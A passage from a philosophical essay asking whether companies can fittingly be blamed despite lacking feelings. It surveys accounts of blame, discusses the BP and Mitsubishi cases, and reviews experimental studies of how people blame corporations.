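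Attributability also comes in degrees. Piovarchy suggests that a government's immoral decision is more blameworthy if every voter supported it than if 51 per cent did. Yet governments sometimes seem more blameworthy when they ignore what voters want. Piovarchy explains this by suggesting that their procedures then contain something like a standing bias. Without an independent way to tell when each explanation applies, the theory could imply that strong and weak voter support both increase blame. A group whose decisions are too haphazard is less of an agent and so less open to blame.

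### Being asked for reasons

David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) divides responsibility into three kinds. Something is *attributable* to you if it expresses who you are, so that others can call you generous or cruel for it. You are *answerable* for it if others can ask for and assess the reasons you took to justify it. You are *accountable* for it if others can hold you to account for flouting the demands of a relationship, for example by angrily reproaching you.

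Shoemaker gives the example of a serial killer's mother who judges her son worthless but cannot stop caring about him. Her love is attributable to her because it shows something deep about her. But Shoemaker thinks she is not answerable for it, since it is not based on reasons and there is no point in demanding that she justify it.

Two stories about a married couple, George and Martha, illustrate the difference between the other two kinds. In the first, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary, although they are her least favourite flowers and she has dropped many hints about what she would like. She is disappointed and eventually gives up hoping. In the second, she discovers that he has had several affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks George is answerable in the first story and accountable in the second.

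Smith (2012), in a reply also called *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On Smith's view, we are responsible for whatever reflects our judgements about reasons, including most of our beliefs and emotions, but not for our height, because it would make no sense to ask us to justify it. To blame people is, at least implicitly, to demand that they justify themselves.

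Smith suspects that the killer's mother does have reasons, which lie in the life she has shared with her son. A woman who had given him up at birth would probably not feel the same. Smith also doubts that explaining someone's behaviour is enough for responsibility. We might call a man a coward for not visiting an injured friend in hospital, but we would take it back on learning that he has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. George's affairs are a worse failing than the carnations, which is enough to explain why Martha reacts more strongly to them. Losing her temper over the flowers would not change George or what he did.

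Smith admits that examples cannot settle the dispute about the mother. The argument about George is more convincing, but George has all the usual human capacities. His case therefore doesn't show whether something else could give reasons and yet be an unfit target for anger, as some philosophers believe companies are.

Companies are good candidates for answerability, since they keep records of their decisions and have spokespeople to explain them. Cases in which nobody decided anything are harder. Suppose a bank develops a habit of secrecy over decades. Shoemaker might say that the secrecy is attributable to the bank even though the bank has no reasons to give for it. Smith holds that people can be answerable for judgements they are not aware of, such as those reflected in racist reactions that conflict with their stated beliefs. By the same reasoning, we could ask the bank to defend the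 low opinion of its customers that its secrecy implies.

### Protest and withdrawal

Other philosophers define blame by what it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pamela Hieronymi and Matthew Talbert treat resentment as a powerful form of protest. In later work, Smith argues that a change of attitude towards a wrongdoer counts as blame only if it serves as a protest, and that blame requires no particular emotion.

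Piovarchy adopts this account for companies. When ACME poisons the villagers' water, it treats them as though they did not matter, and the villagers reject that attitude by blaming the company. They may be addressing one another, the public or the company's staff as much as the company itself. This helps explain why we sometimes blame people who already feel guilty, or who will never hear that we blame them. Someone can protest by storming off, and students in a classroom can blame a foreign government without expecting a response.

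Child (2022), in *What is the point of blaming corporations?*, argues that blame gives companies an incentive to behave better, but that its true value lies in preserving the blamers' dignity and self-respect. That is a good reason to speak up when a company ignores you, but it doesn't show that the company is guilty, since people can also defend their self-respect by blaming the wrong culprit.

One difficulty for protest accounts is that people often blame in silence, whereas protest seems to need expression. Another is that it may be impossible to define moral protest without mentioning blame. The second difficulty matters more for companies, because people also protest against taxes and motorways, which nobody considers morally responsible. To count as blame, a protest must be directed at an attitude its target holds. The protest account therefore requires a company to have attitudes of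 its own, though it does not require the company to listen.

On T. M. Scanlon's account, to blame someone is to judge that their attitudes have impaired your relationship with them, and to change your own attitudes and intentions accordingly. If a friend betrays a confidence, for example, you may stop trusting them. The person who paid extra to avoid United seems to have blamed the airline in this way. A company can be a target of this kind of blame if its attitudes can impair its relationships with people such as customers and employees.

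R. Jay Wallace complains that Scanlon "leaves the blame out of blame". A traveller might avoid United much as she avoids a road that often floods. Scanlon can answer that she is responding to what United's conduct shows about its regard for passengers, which has no parallel with the road. But Wallace thinks even this response could lack the condemnation we expect in blame.

Another problem, raised by George Sher, is that we can blame strangers, such as the thief who steals our car. Scanlon replies that all rational agents stand in a moral relationship to one another. Villagers who never bought anything from ACME would have to base their blame on this relationship. But if it requires mutual concern, ACME may have a claim to the villagers' concern too. Anyone who defends blaming things that lack moral standing must therefore say that the relationship can be one-sided. Trust may be a useful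 comparison, since we can withdraw our trust from a bank without ever having owed it concern for its own sake.

### Resentment and the demand behind it

In the 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson argued that we expect good will from one another and naturally respond to its presence or absence with what he called *reactive attitudes*. These include gratitude, resentment at a wrong done to oneself, indignation at a wrong done to someone else, and guilt. Strawson thought that these attitudes have their own standards and need no outside justification, such as a proof that we have free will. An excuse shows that the person did not violate the demand for good will, while an exemption shows that the demand does not apply to them, as with a very young child. We take what Strawson called the *objective attitude* towards someone who is exempt, and treat them as something to manage or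 train.

On Wallace's account, to blame someone you must feel resentment or indignation toward them, but you can hold them responsible just by judging that such a feeling would be appropriate. Sher objects that we can blame Nero for the burning of Rome without feeling anything about it. Wallace would say that we then only judge Nero blameworthy.

In Wallace's account, the person who blames has the emotion, which does not imply that the target must also be able to feel. People who are furious with a company plainly have the emotion. The dispute is about whether the company's lack of feeling exempts it, as immaturity exempts a child. Shoemaker (2019) argues that companies can be blameworthy but, paradoxically, cannot be proper targets of angry blame because they cannot feel remorse. Morrison and colleagues respond that this depends on what resentful people ask of the target, which may be only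 recognition.

This idea comes from Stephen Darwall's *second-personal* account of morality. On this account, to blame someone is to address a demand to them, assuming that you have the authority to make it and that they can recognise this authority. Suppose Jane tells John that he is harassing her. If he stops only because harassment is bad in general, he has treated her complaint as information. He recognises her authority if he takes her demand as a reason to stop because it comes from her.

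Morrison and colleagues derive three conditions for corporate moral agency from Darwall's account. The Attitude Condition requires that outsiders be able to form reactive attitudes towards the company itself. This is easier with a large firm that has a strong brand than with a small one. When a Colorado bakery refused to sell wedding cakes to same-sex couples, for instance, most of the anger seems to have been aimed at its owner.

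The Address Condition requires that people be able to start a dialogue with the company by expressing these attitudes. Addressing a company, unlike addressing a person, requires a forum, such as a complaints form, a court or social media. Everyone with a complaint, or someone who represents them, must have access to a forum, and the complaint must reach the people who make decisions. Hiring someone to read Twitter isn't enough if they have no duty to pass anything on. Morrison and colleagues accept that a government weakens companies' claim to moral agency when it blocks social media or undermines campaign groups. This result is odd, because closing a forum doesn't change how a company reasons.

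The Authority Condition is the most demanding. The company must treat other people as sources of moral reasons, consider its conduct from their point of view, and then either justify itself or make amends and change. A company that listens to complaints only because they might reduce sales does not meet the condition. Morrison and colleagues do not claim that any real company meets all three conditions.

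An imaginary charity, ImpactCo, illustrates how an organization can fail to be a moral agent at all on the second-personal account. ImpactCo runs good schools in poor countries and learns that a staff member has sexually abused children at one of them. It weighs justice for the children against the donations it would lose, and covers up the crime. ImpactCo can reason about its goals and act on its conclusions, but it fails to be a moral agent because its culture allows the victims to count only as a threat to its mission.

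An attributionist would conclude the opposite, that ImpactCo is blameworthy precisely because it treats abused children as a threat to fundraising. The second-personal view is hard to accept here as an account of all blame. The victims complain that the charity does not recognise their claims, and it would be strange if their complaint failed because it was true. The view is more plausible as an account of one kind of blame, because it may make no sense to address a demand to something that cannot register it as a demand, even if we can still condemn it and protest against what it does.

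ImpactCo might also be able to recognise the children's claims but fail to do so. Morrison and colleagues say that most of its members cannot imagine working in any other way, but De Haan would probably treat this as a ruthless culture that the members could abandon. The same uncertainty affects real companies. Morrison and colleagues note that a firm that justifies everything it does by its profits may be incapable of recognising other people's authority, or it may be capable and acting immorally. Only the first would exempt it from blame, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which is true.

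### Blame without responsibility

A possible compromise between the two sides is that companies are autonomous agents and we are justified in blaming them, but they are not morally responsible for anything. We could then keep blaming companies without admitting them to the moral community. Salviato defends a related position in a doctoral thesis, denying that companies have the autonomy of moral agents but giving instrumental reasons for treating them as responsible.

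The compromise of blaming a company without holding it responsible is coherent if "responsible" means only "accountable" in Shoemaker's sense. We could then judge the company's character and demand its reasons while admitting that it is not a fitting target for anger. But the company would still be responsible in Shoemaker's other two senses, so the compromise would limit its responsibility rather than remove it.

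If companies are not responsible in any sense, it is unclear what could make blaming them fitting, as opposed to useful. Morrison and colleagues imagine that Jane has a severe cognitive impairment and that John finds it useful to resent her because other people respond well to it. On Darwall's view, John does not really feel resentment, however similar it seems to him, because its usefulness is the wrong kind of reason for it. We also scold dogs to train them, without believing that they have done anything morally wrong.

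A regulator could take the same attitude toward a company. But the people who spoke at Purdue's sentencing were accusing it of having wronged them. They might also have hoped to deter other firms, but they were not trying to train Purdue, since it was about to be dissolved. The compromise implies that their accusation was false.

Defenders of the compromise face a further problem if they grant that companies have real autonomy. Suppose a company met List and Pettit's conditions and did wrong without excuse. Anyone who still denies that it is responsible has to say what it lacks. The obvious candidates are feeling and moral understanding, but a defender who names either must also explain why responsibility requires it when blame does not.

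The table sets out what each account of blame requires of its target.

| Blame as | Agency | Uptake | Feeling | Does a company qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A judgement of fault** | Conduct that expresses the target's own attitudes | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, if it has attitudes of its own |
| **A demand for reasons** | Conduct that reflects judgements about reasons | Ability to defend or revise those judgements | Not needed | Yes, if it can explain itself |
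| **Protest** | An attitude to protest against | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, if the attitude is its own |
| **A changed relationship** | Attitudes that can impair a relationship | Not needed | Not needed | Plausibly for customers and staff; less clearly for strangers |
| **Resentment or indignation** | Capacity to show good or ill will | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| **A second-personal demand** | Ability to deliberate and commit itself | Recognition of other people's authority | Not needed, according to Morrison and colleagues | Only if it treats complaints as reasons in themselves |

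## Guilt and remorse in something that cannot feel

When we angrily blame people, we usually want them to feel bad about what they did. A company can't feel bad about anything. So if blame is fitting only towards something that can respond with guilt or remorse, we are wrong to blame companies, however well they reason and however much control they have over what they do.

1. To blame a wrongdoer is to demand guilt or remorse.
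2. Such a demand is fitting only if the wrongdoer is capable of guilt or remorse.
3. Guilt and remorse have to be felt.
4. Companies feel nothing.

So it is never fitting to blame a company.

The second premise doesn't require that the demand have any chance of success. A hostage can demand release with no chance of getting it. We can blame a murderer who has died because he was capable of guilt when he killed, whereas a company is never capable of guilt.

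Hardly anyone disputes that companies feel nothing. Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, knows of nobody who clearly believes that groups are conscious, although Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that some probably are if materialism is true. Baddorf adds that if companies could feel pain, we would have a reason not to injure them. So anyone who defended corporate blame by claiming that companies have feelings would have to count them as moral patients, and companies would no longer be an example of blame without welfare. The argument is open to challenge on its other three premises.

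### Why blame might need a target with feelings

Michael McKenna's version of the objection, in *Collective responsibility and an agent meaning theory* (2006), builds on Strawson's account of the reactive attitudes. Shoemaker's *Blameworthy but Unblamable* (2019) explains that McKenna thinks of resentment as a message demanding good will, which makes sense only if its target can understand emotional messages. McKenna compares moral life to a conversation. If I walk past you at a party without a word, my action means something to you, much as a remark would, and if you object I should be ready to explain myself or make amends. To take part, I have to know how others will interpret what I do, and that requires sharing their emotional language. McKenna infers that only something that can resent others is a fitting target of resentment.

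McKenna strongly doubts that companies have these abilities. They can still break moral rules, and we can still make them pay for the damage, but on this view "blaming" the company itself could mean no more than that. The doubt is about existing companies, so it leaves open that a different sort of company might qualify. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, also point out that a company can draw on its members' understanding of other people without giving up its own judgement.

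*The Unemotional Corporation* (Sepinwall, 2014) emphasises how unpleasant it is to be blamed. A person's stomach sinks and she cringes inwardly, and causing such sensations may be a large part of the point of blame. In a chapter on corporate wrongdoing, Sepinwall argues that even if a company is a moral agent, it isn't blameworthy, because a fitting target of blame must be able to experience guilt. This conflicts with the view that judgement and control are enough to make something blameworthy.

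According to Morrison and colleagues, Sepinwall thinks the pain of guilt matters partly because it leads guilty people to behave better. On Strawson's view, however, that is a reason to manage wrongdoers rather than to resent them. Companies' inability to feel this pain would rule out resenting them only if the pain were part of what we demand when we resent someone.

Baddorf argues that accountability requires the capacity to feel. If you insult me and I am angry with you, I want an apology and better behaviour in future, but I also want you to understand what the insult was like for me. You can't fully understand that without feeling something of it yourself. On this view, people with little empathy are less than fully fitting targets for this sort of anger, and companies are not fitting targets because they have no experiences at all. Baddorf accepts that companies can still be responsible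 in Shoemaker's other two senses.

A second argument in the same paper depends on a theory of mind. The words in a notebook are about something only because of their connection with conscious beings, and Baddorf thinks the same is true of a company's judgements. On Baddorf's preferred theory, these judgements have meaning because an ideal observer would find it useful to interpret the company as having them. The argument is that whether something is accountable shouldn't depend on what an observer finds useful. But this may also count against holding companies answerable for their judgements, which Baddorf still wants to do. It is hard to see why usefulness to an observer would justify demanding reasons from a company if it can't justify anger at one.

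### What guilt and indignation do

Björnsson and Hess reject the premise that guilt has to be felt, at least for the purposes of responsibility. They ask which features of guilt and indignation a moral agent needs, and whether a company could have those features. A state that has them is a "moral equivalent" of the emotion, even if nobody feels it. They conclude that if companies can have beliefs, aims and intentions of their own, they can also have moral equivalents of guilt and indignation, though they don't claim that companies literally have emotions.

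The main features they identify are these.

| | Indignation | Guilt |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief** | Someone else did something bad out of ill will or a lack of proper regard | I did something bad out of ill will or a lack of proper regard |
| **Attention** | Fixed on the other's responsibility | Fixed on my own responsibility |
| **Motivation** | To express anger, keep one's distance or punish | To express regret, accept harsh treatment and compensate the victims |
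| **Readiness to relent or change** | Anger fades if the wrongdoer shows guilt and a willingness to change, and grows otherwise | I am willing to change, and to show it |
| **Directness** | The wrong itself provokes the response, whether or not anger is useful | The wrong itself provokes the response, whether or not remorse is useful |

The two emotions fit together, because guilt supplies what indignation demands.

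Björnsson and Hess illustrate their case with an imaginary chemical company called Acme, which is committed to both making a profit and protecting the environment. It is more scrupulous than the forest-felling ACME in Piovarchy's example. After Acme begins producing steel additives, a rival, B-Corp, publishes detailed evidence that the new production line is polluting a river. Acme investigates and finds that the design left out safety measures and that the line has used too much solvent. The board votes to adopt the position that Acme is responsible. The company then reprimands the managers who designed the line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and begins expensive preparations to clean up the river. It also becomes almost obsequious about other environmental matters.

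Later the consultants discover that the pollution came from B-Corp's own plant, and that B-Corp probably accused Acme to avoid the blame. Acme responds with the equivalent of indignation. It withdraws its apologies, publishes the findings and considers how to retaliate, and the proposals get harsher each time B-Corp denies what it did.

Acme's employees need not feel any of this. Many might have thought from the start that the accusation was a mistake and still carried out the company's policy, just as they would have worked on a product they expected to fail. Guilt can also spread through a company without anyone deciding that it should. After the outcry, employees might become more careful with solvents without thinking about it, and their colleagues might encourage them, until working carefully is normal at Acme.

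Björnsson and Hess argue that Acme may compensate victims because it holds that this is what one does after causing harm, rather than only to protect its reputation, as a sceptic will suspect. Acme may have first adopted that position for the sake of its image, but humans may also have evolved guilt because it was useful, and we don't conclude that everyone who feels guilty is calculating.

That leaves the pain of guilt. Following the philosopher Paul Russell, Björnsson and Hess consider two functions of moral feelings. These feelings motivate us directly, so that we respond to our own wrongdoing and not just to the threat of punishment, and they keep our attention on morally important facts that we might otherwise overlook. A company can achieve both with policies, promotions and penalties, or by giving authority to people who are good at noticing moral problems. Once something else serves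 these functions, Björnsson and Hess see no further role for the way guilt feels, and they challenge sceptics to name one.

Angry people may want the wrongdoer to suffer, and an organisation cannot feel pain. Björnsson and Hess think that pain satisfies angry people because it is disruptive and unwanted, and that an organisation with the equivalent of guilt will also be in a disruptive, unwanted state. Its new values will conflict with its old habits and commitments, and it will be motivated to end the conflict. This is the weakest part of their reply. A badly planned merger also causes unwanted disruption, but it would be strange if that satisfied a victim's anger. If they say that the disruption is bad for the company, as pain is bad for a person, they have given the company something close to welfare. They deny that being a moral agent makes a company a moral patient, so they would do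 better to say only that anger does not require the wrongdoer to suffer.

Baddorf objects that the two jobs Björnsson and Hess assign to feelings, directing attention and motivating, aren't specifically moral. A gym teacher might embarrass pupils so that they notice how badly they are playing, apologise to their teammates and try harder, yet nobody thinks the pupils have done anything immoral. Baddorf concludes that Björnsson and Hess have shown only that companies can be answerable. But the first feature of guilt on Björnsson and Hess's list is the belief that one acted out of ill will or a lack of regard for someone, and the pupils don't believe that about themselves. The example leaves out what makes Acme's response a moral one, so it adds little to Baddorf's main claim that a wrongdoer has to feel something of what the victim went through.

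### Anger at BP

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded, killing eleven workers. Nearly five million barrels of oil leaked into the sea. Shoemaker, who was living in New Orleans, recalls that everyone was angry, especially as evidence of negligence came to light, but that they couldn't find the right target for their anger. Many people protested at BP petrol stations and boycotted them, but BP had sold its stations years earlier, so the boycott hurt independent owners. The anger soon faded because people had no suitable target for it.

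People had trouble finding BP, but that doesn't show that they were wrong to be angry with it, since a fugitive may be just as hard to find. Shoemaker thinks there was a more basic difficulty. Anger at a company's chief executive makes sense because the chief executive is a human being. Anger at the company is more puzzling when it acts wrongly on a decision that no member endorsed or deserves blame for. Shoemaker calls this the *pure case* and thinks that anger at the company then has no proper target.

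Shoemaker grants Björnsson and Hess that companies can have an equivalent of guilt, but thinks angry blame demands remorse, for which they have no equivalent. To find out what angry people want, Shoemaker looks at what makes them stop being angry. Suppose you promised to help me move house and didn't turn up. I might forgive you if you admitted your fault, apologised, made up for the trouble or resolved to do better. Psychologists have found that all of these make forgiveness more likely, but sincere remorse is by far the best predictor. Shoemaker infers that we value the other responses mainly as signs of remorse. If I learned that you had faked your remorse to regain my favour, I would probably take back my forgiveness.

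Guilt and remorse overlap, but Shoemaker distinguishes them by what they lead people to do. Guilt makes people want to repair a relationship, while remorse makes them go over the damage repeatedly. A remorseful person sees the loss through the victim's eyes, feels something of what it was like to suffer it, and brings that pain back to their own point of view. You could feel remorse for hurting a friend with a hard truth that you were right to tell. No company procedure can replace remorse, because remorse consists in seeing and feeling the harm from someone else's side, and it matters for more than what it makes people do or learn.

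This answers Björnsson and Hess's challenge to explain what feeling adds, but it assumes that anger is fitting only towards those who could earn forgiveness. The research doesn't show that. It describes what usually leads people to forgive one another, and some wrongdoers may deserve resentment that nothing could end. Shoemaker's view also has an awkward consequence for human beings. He thinks psychopaths may deserve disdain for their cruelty but are not fitting targets for anger, because they lack empathy. Many of their victims would find that hard to accept.

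Some autistic people don't respond to others with the usual emotions, yet they recognise what others may demand of them and act on it. Morrison and colleagues conclude that we can fittingly resent such people when they do wrong. This counts against the view that accountability requires the usual form of empathy. But autistic people do have feelings, so it doesn't follow that something with no feelings at all could be accountable.

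### Blameworthy but unblamable

Companies can weigh reasons and act on their decisions, so they seem blameworthy when they do wrong. But they can't feel remorse, so they seem *unblamable*, meaning that angry blame doesn't fit them. If whatever is blameworthy must also be blamable, there seems to be a paradox, because companies are both responsible and not responsible for what they do.

One reply is that blame is a form of protest, and we can protest against a company even if it has no emotions. Shoemaker tests this idea with the example of an enslaved man who angrily blames his owner. The owner is only amused, yet the man's blame seems fitting because he is standing up for himself. Shoemaker agrees that this is blame, but thinks we can want more from blame than protest. If the man's anger shocked the owner into seeing with horror what he had done, we would feel that it had achieved something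 that protest alone had not.

Shoemaker also argues that protest can occur without blame, and blame without protest. When Sister Helen Prejean, an American campaigner against the death penalty, leads a candlelit vigil outside a prison, she protests against an execution without blaming anyone. And we sometimes blame people we love for lapses caused by weakness of will. They have never doubted that we matter, so there is no insulting attitude to protest against. These cases count against treating all blame as protest but, as Shoemaker accepts, protest can still be one kind of blame.

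Shoemaker dissolves the paradox by dropping the assumption that there is only one kind of responsibility. His three kinds depend on different capacities, and something can have one without the others. People with certain forms of clinical depression, for instance, may have plenty of regard for others, although their behaviour doesn't reflect what they care about. Companies have the capacities for answerability, and can have an equivalent of regret, which is directed at bad decisions and leads to changes of policy, but they lack the emotional empathy that accountability requires. So a company can be both blameworthy and blamable in the answerability sense, and neither in the accountability sense. "Blameworthy but unblamable" describes the puzzle and not Shoemaker's final view, on which no company deserves anger that we are unable to deliver.

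### Could a company be sincere?

Gunnar Björnsson put a further case to Shoemaker, in which BP replies to an angry letter by showing that it understands the outrage. It brings in independent experts, admits that it gave too little thought to safety, does all it reasonably can to repair the damage, and meets regularly to review what it might have done differently. The reader concludes that BP isn't just trying to get rid of critics. Björnsson asked why anyone would need BP to feel something as well.

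Shoemaker answers that BP has met the demands of protest, which requires only decisions and actions, but that angry blame requires more. If I doubt that a person's apology is sincere, a fact about their feelings would settle the question. In BP's case, all the facts are already known, and none of them could show whether its remorse is sincere.

Morrison and colleagues reply that we can never be certain of another person's sincerity either, and have to rely on credible signals. This misses part of the point, because a fact that is hard to discover is different from a fact that doesn't exist. But Shoemaker is too quick to say that there would be nothing more to discover about BP. Suppose someone found minutes showing that the board had agreed to keep apologising until the press lost interest. BP's apology would then be insincere in the ordinary sense. Minutes showing that the board had accepted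 large costs because it thought the company owed this to the victims would count in favour of the apology's sincerity. Neither document would reveal a feeling, and Shoemaker can insist that angry people want feeling, but that is an argument about remorse, and the question of sincerity adds nothing to it.

Shoemaker eventually concedes that sincerity may be what matters, and that painful remorse may be just the way human beings show it. The economist Robert Frank has argued that emotions work as *commitment devices*: they are hard to fake and work against our short-term interests, so they show others that we can be trusted. A company could install its own device, an automatic response to its wrongdoing that it can't call off when profits suffer. The response would have to cost enough to convince people that the company meant to make amends, and the company couldn't treat that cost as an ordinary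 business expense. Shoemaker thinks that companies with such devices could be accountable to some extent, though existing companies are not.

This concession undermines much of the earlier argument. If a costly procedure could make a company even partly accountable, accountability does not always require seeing a harm from the victim's point of view. Shoemaker could withdraw the concession and keep the stricter view, but would need to explain why victims could still demand something from a company that reliably made costly amends. The best explanation is probably the original one, that victims want someone to know what the harm was like.

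### Mitsubishi's apology to James Murphy

James Murphy was one of several hundred American prisoners of war who had to work in Mitsubishi's Osarizawa copper mine in 1944 and 1945. The prisoners had heating for only two hours a day, and many died of pneumonia. LeBar (2019), in *Corporations, Moral Agency, and Reactive Attitudes*, recounts how the company, now called Mitsubishi Materials, apologised to Murphy seventy years later.

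In 2009, Japan's ambassador to the United States had offered a "heartfelt apology" to the many people who suffered in the war, including prisoners. Many of the former prisoners in the audience, including Murphy, turned their backs and left. Mitsubishi was willing to apologise for what it had done only if it was sure beforehand that someone would accept, and Murphy was the only survivor well enough to do so. On 19 July 2015 he met seven of the company's representatives in Los Angeles, while the press waited elsewhere. They apologised for depriving the prisoners of food, water, medical treatment and sanitation, and a senior executive spoke of "a pained sense of ethical responsibility as a fellow human being". Then all seven stood and bowed to him from the waist. Murphy said, "I wasn't expecting so much feeling to be put into it."

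It is unclear who apologised to the man Mitsubishi had wronged during the war. The executives who had the feelings had joined the company long afterwards and had done him no wrong, while the company that had wronged him felt nothing. The senior executive spoke of feeling something "as a fellow human being", which a company cannot do.

LeBar thinks the case creates a conflict between two common beliefs: that companies are full members of the moral community, and that full members must be capable of the whole range of reactive attitudes. One could give companies a lower grade of membership, but LeBar fears that people might then use the same reasoning against human beings with limited emotions. LeBar also doubts that a procedure could have done what the executives did for Murphy. A wife might feel embarrassed for a husband who slips and falls because she can imagine sharing his point of view.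 The executives did not feel remorse on Mitsubishi's behalf in this way, because the company has no point of view to share.

LeBar's own suggestion develops an idea of Peter French's. A company's rules can turn an employee's signature into the company's contract, so perhaps they can also turn an executive's remorse into the company's. On this view, Mitsubishi made these seven people its "affective agents" by authorising them to apologise, and their feelings counted as its own. LeBar presents this as an account of how we interpret and ascribe attitudes, and doesn't claim that the company acquires experiences.

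That explains why the apology was Mitsubishi's and not just seven strangers' expression of sympathy, but it doesn't give Shoemaker what he asks for. A company's rules can settle what a signature counts as because contracts are a human convention, but convention doesn't settle whether anyone has felt a harm from the victim's point of view. If remorse means that the wrongdoer feels the harm in this way, the executives could share Murphy's pain without Mitsubishi doing so. LeBar could reply that Murphy accepted the apology as the company's own. His acceptance shows that the apology worked for him, and perhaps that people want less from companies than Shoemaker supposes, but not that Mitsubishi was remorseful.

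The executives' feelings may have been sincere, and Murphy, who was in the room with them, was in a good position to judge. Mitsubishi's own sincerity depends on why it acted, and the evidence about that is mixed. Its insistence on a guarantee that the apology would be accepted looks like self-protection. The private meeting suggests that it meant the apology for the people it had wronged, as LeBar emphasises, although LeBar also mentions the executives' reluctance to face public shame. Björnsson and Hess would want to know whether the company apologised because it accepted that it had done wrong, and whether it changed anything as a result.

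It is also unclear how much the feeling mattered to Murphy. LeBar contrasts the 2015 apology with the ambassador's, but they differed in other ways. The ambassador spoke for a government and addressed a huge group in general terms, while Mitsubishi admitted specific wrongs to a man it had forced to work in its mine. A written apology from Mitsubishi with the same admissions would have been a better test, but Murphy never received one.

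### What is left of blame

If Shoemaker is right, we can still judge that a company did wrong, disapprove of its decisions, demand its reasons and protest until it makes amends. Shoemaker is less sure that we can despise its character, because a full character involves caring about things emotionally. Baddorf allows intense disappointment, and perhaps even outrage that such a thing happened. We lose the kind of resentment that includes a demand for the wrongdoer to feel and understand it. We also lose forgiveness that responds to remorse, so we could accept a company's apology and stop protesting, but not forgive it as we forgive a friend.

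The objection that corporations cannot feel guilt or remorse rules out corporate blame altogether only if all blame demands those feelings. Sepinwall concludes that companies are not blameworthy at all, but her reasons apply to blame that is meant to make its target feel bad. A customer who condemns a bank's decision and asks it to justify itself isn't necessarily trying to make the bank feel bad. The bank's capacity to judge and control what it does may be enough for this kind of blame, and that capacity doesn't require welfare.

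On Shoemaker's view, the relatives who spoke at Purdue's sentencing could fittingly condemn the company but not demand that it feel their loss. For many victims, condemnation alone will not be enough. The relatives could make that demand of the people who ran the company. In Corporate Crime Reporter's interview *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, Sepinwall likewise said that senior managers are probably the ones who deserve our indignation. Managers are fitting targets when they knew, or should have known, what was happening. But in the pure case no member of the company deserves blame, so the victims' anger would have no fitting target among its members either.

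## Experiments on how people blame companies

Psychologists and experimental philosophers have found that people are generally willing to blame companies. This is surprising if ordinary blame works as Shoemaker and Sepinwall describe. Shoemaker thinks that angry people want remorse, and Sepinwall thinks that much of the point of blame is to make its target feel bad. On either view, one would expect people to hold back from blaming anything they think can't feel.

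### Agency and experience

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 online surveys from 2,040 people. In each survey, respondents compared thirteen characters, two at a time, on a five-point scale. The characters included an infant, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a frog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Most surveys were about one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain. In others, respondents made a personal judgement, such as which character would deserve more punishment if both had caused someone's death.

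The capacities fell into two groups. *Experience* covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and six others, while *agency* covered self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Judgements about who deserved punishment correlated more strongly with agency (0.82) than with experience (0.22). Reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with experience (0.85) than with agency (0.26). Gray and colleagues therefore link agency to being a moral agent and experience to being a moral patient. People rated God high in agency and low in experience, so they can at least conceive of a mind with much agency and little experience.

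These correlations are across only thirteen characters, none of which was a company. The agency scale also included a capacity for morality, so it is not very surprising that it predicted who was judged to deserve punishment.

In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people to rate sentences about an imaginary Acme Corporation. People accepted some psychological descriptions of the company but, according to Scientific American, balked at saying it was "experiencing great joy" or "getting depressed". Knobe and Prinz also found that people would ascribe some emotions to a company as long as the sentence didn't say that the company *feels* them. Other researchers found no significant difference between "Microsoft is depressed" and "Microsoft is feeling depressed", so the word "feeling" may matter less than Knobe and Prinz supposed.

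People seem to attribute less feeling than thought to companies, but they don't flatly deny that companies feel. In *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings, increasing punishment satisfaction and apology effectiveness*, Tang and Gray described a fictional manufacturer and showed some people a picture of its headquarters. On a scale from 1 to 7, these people gave the company an average of 5.26 for planning, thinking and acting, and 3.58 for emotions, feelings and desires. The rating for feelings was well below the rating for thinking, but close to the scale's midpoint of 4.

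### Anger without sympathy

Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier's *Corporations are Cyborgs* (2014) reports four experiments on whether this difference affects people's moral reactions. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Are Corporations People, Too?*, people read about either a company or an individual entrepreneur. In the "villain" story, the company or entrepreneur was caught stealing customers' information, and in the "victim" story, a crime bankrupted them. People rated their anger or sympathy on a five-point scale. Companies made people angry as villains. As victims, they drew less sympathy than individuals did, partly because they seemed less able to feel.

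The fact that companies are groups may explain only part of why people feel less for them. *Feeling empathy for organizations* cites earlier studies which found that people are less concerned about groups than about a single individual. But Rai and Diermeier also asked about a sports team, which people saw as high in experience and low in agency. It drew more sympathy and less anger than companies did, although it is also a group. The gap in sympathy also disappeared among senior executives, who thought companies more capable of feeling. Executives may know something about companies that others don't, or they may think of their colleagues when asked about a company.

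Mark Plitt and two colleagues scanned the brains of 42 people as they read about good, bad and neutral acts by companies and individuals. Bad acts by companies provoked stronger negative emotions than bad acts by individuals. Even neutral acts by companies, such as buying a printer, produced brain activity similar to the response to bad acts. This suggests that people are generally suspicious of companies, which could explain some of the anger in Rai and Diermeier's results.

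In a survey reported in PsyPost's *Why are some people less outraged by corporate misdeeds*, 666 US residents each read four stories about corporate misconduct. The survey measured how much agency and experience each person perceived in the companies, along with their moral judgements. Those who were more comfortable with some groups dominating others tended to see less agency in the companies, and the researchers linked this to milder judgements of what the companies had done. The study is correlational, and people might play down a company's agency because they want to excuse it.

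### The same act by a man, a company and a robot

In the studies so far, the wrongdoers differed in many ways at once. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) used the same basic story for three kinds of agent. A farming business called Shill & Co. leaves its potato fields to Jarvis, who uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is either an employee, a subcontractor called Jarvis Ltd., or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions". The versions also varied whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether the season was dry, so that many people suffered serious health effects, or so rainy that nobody was harmed.

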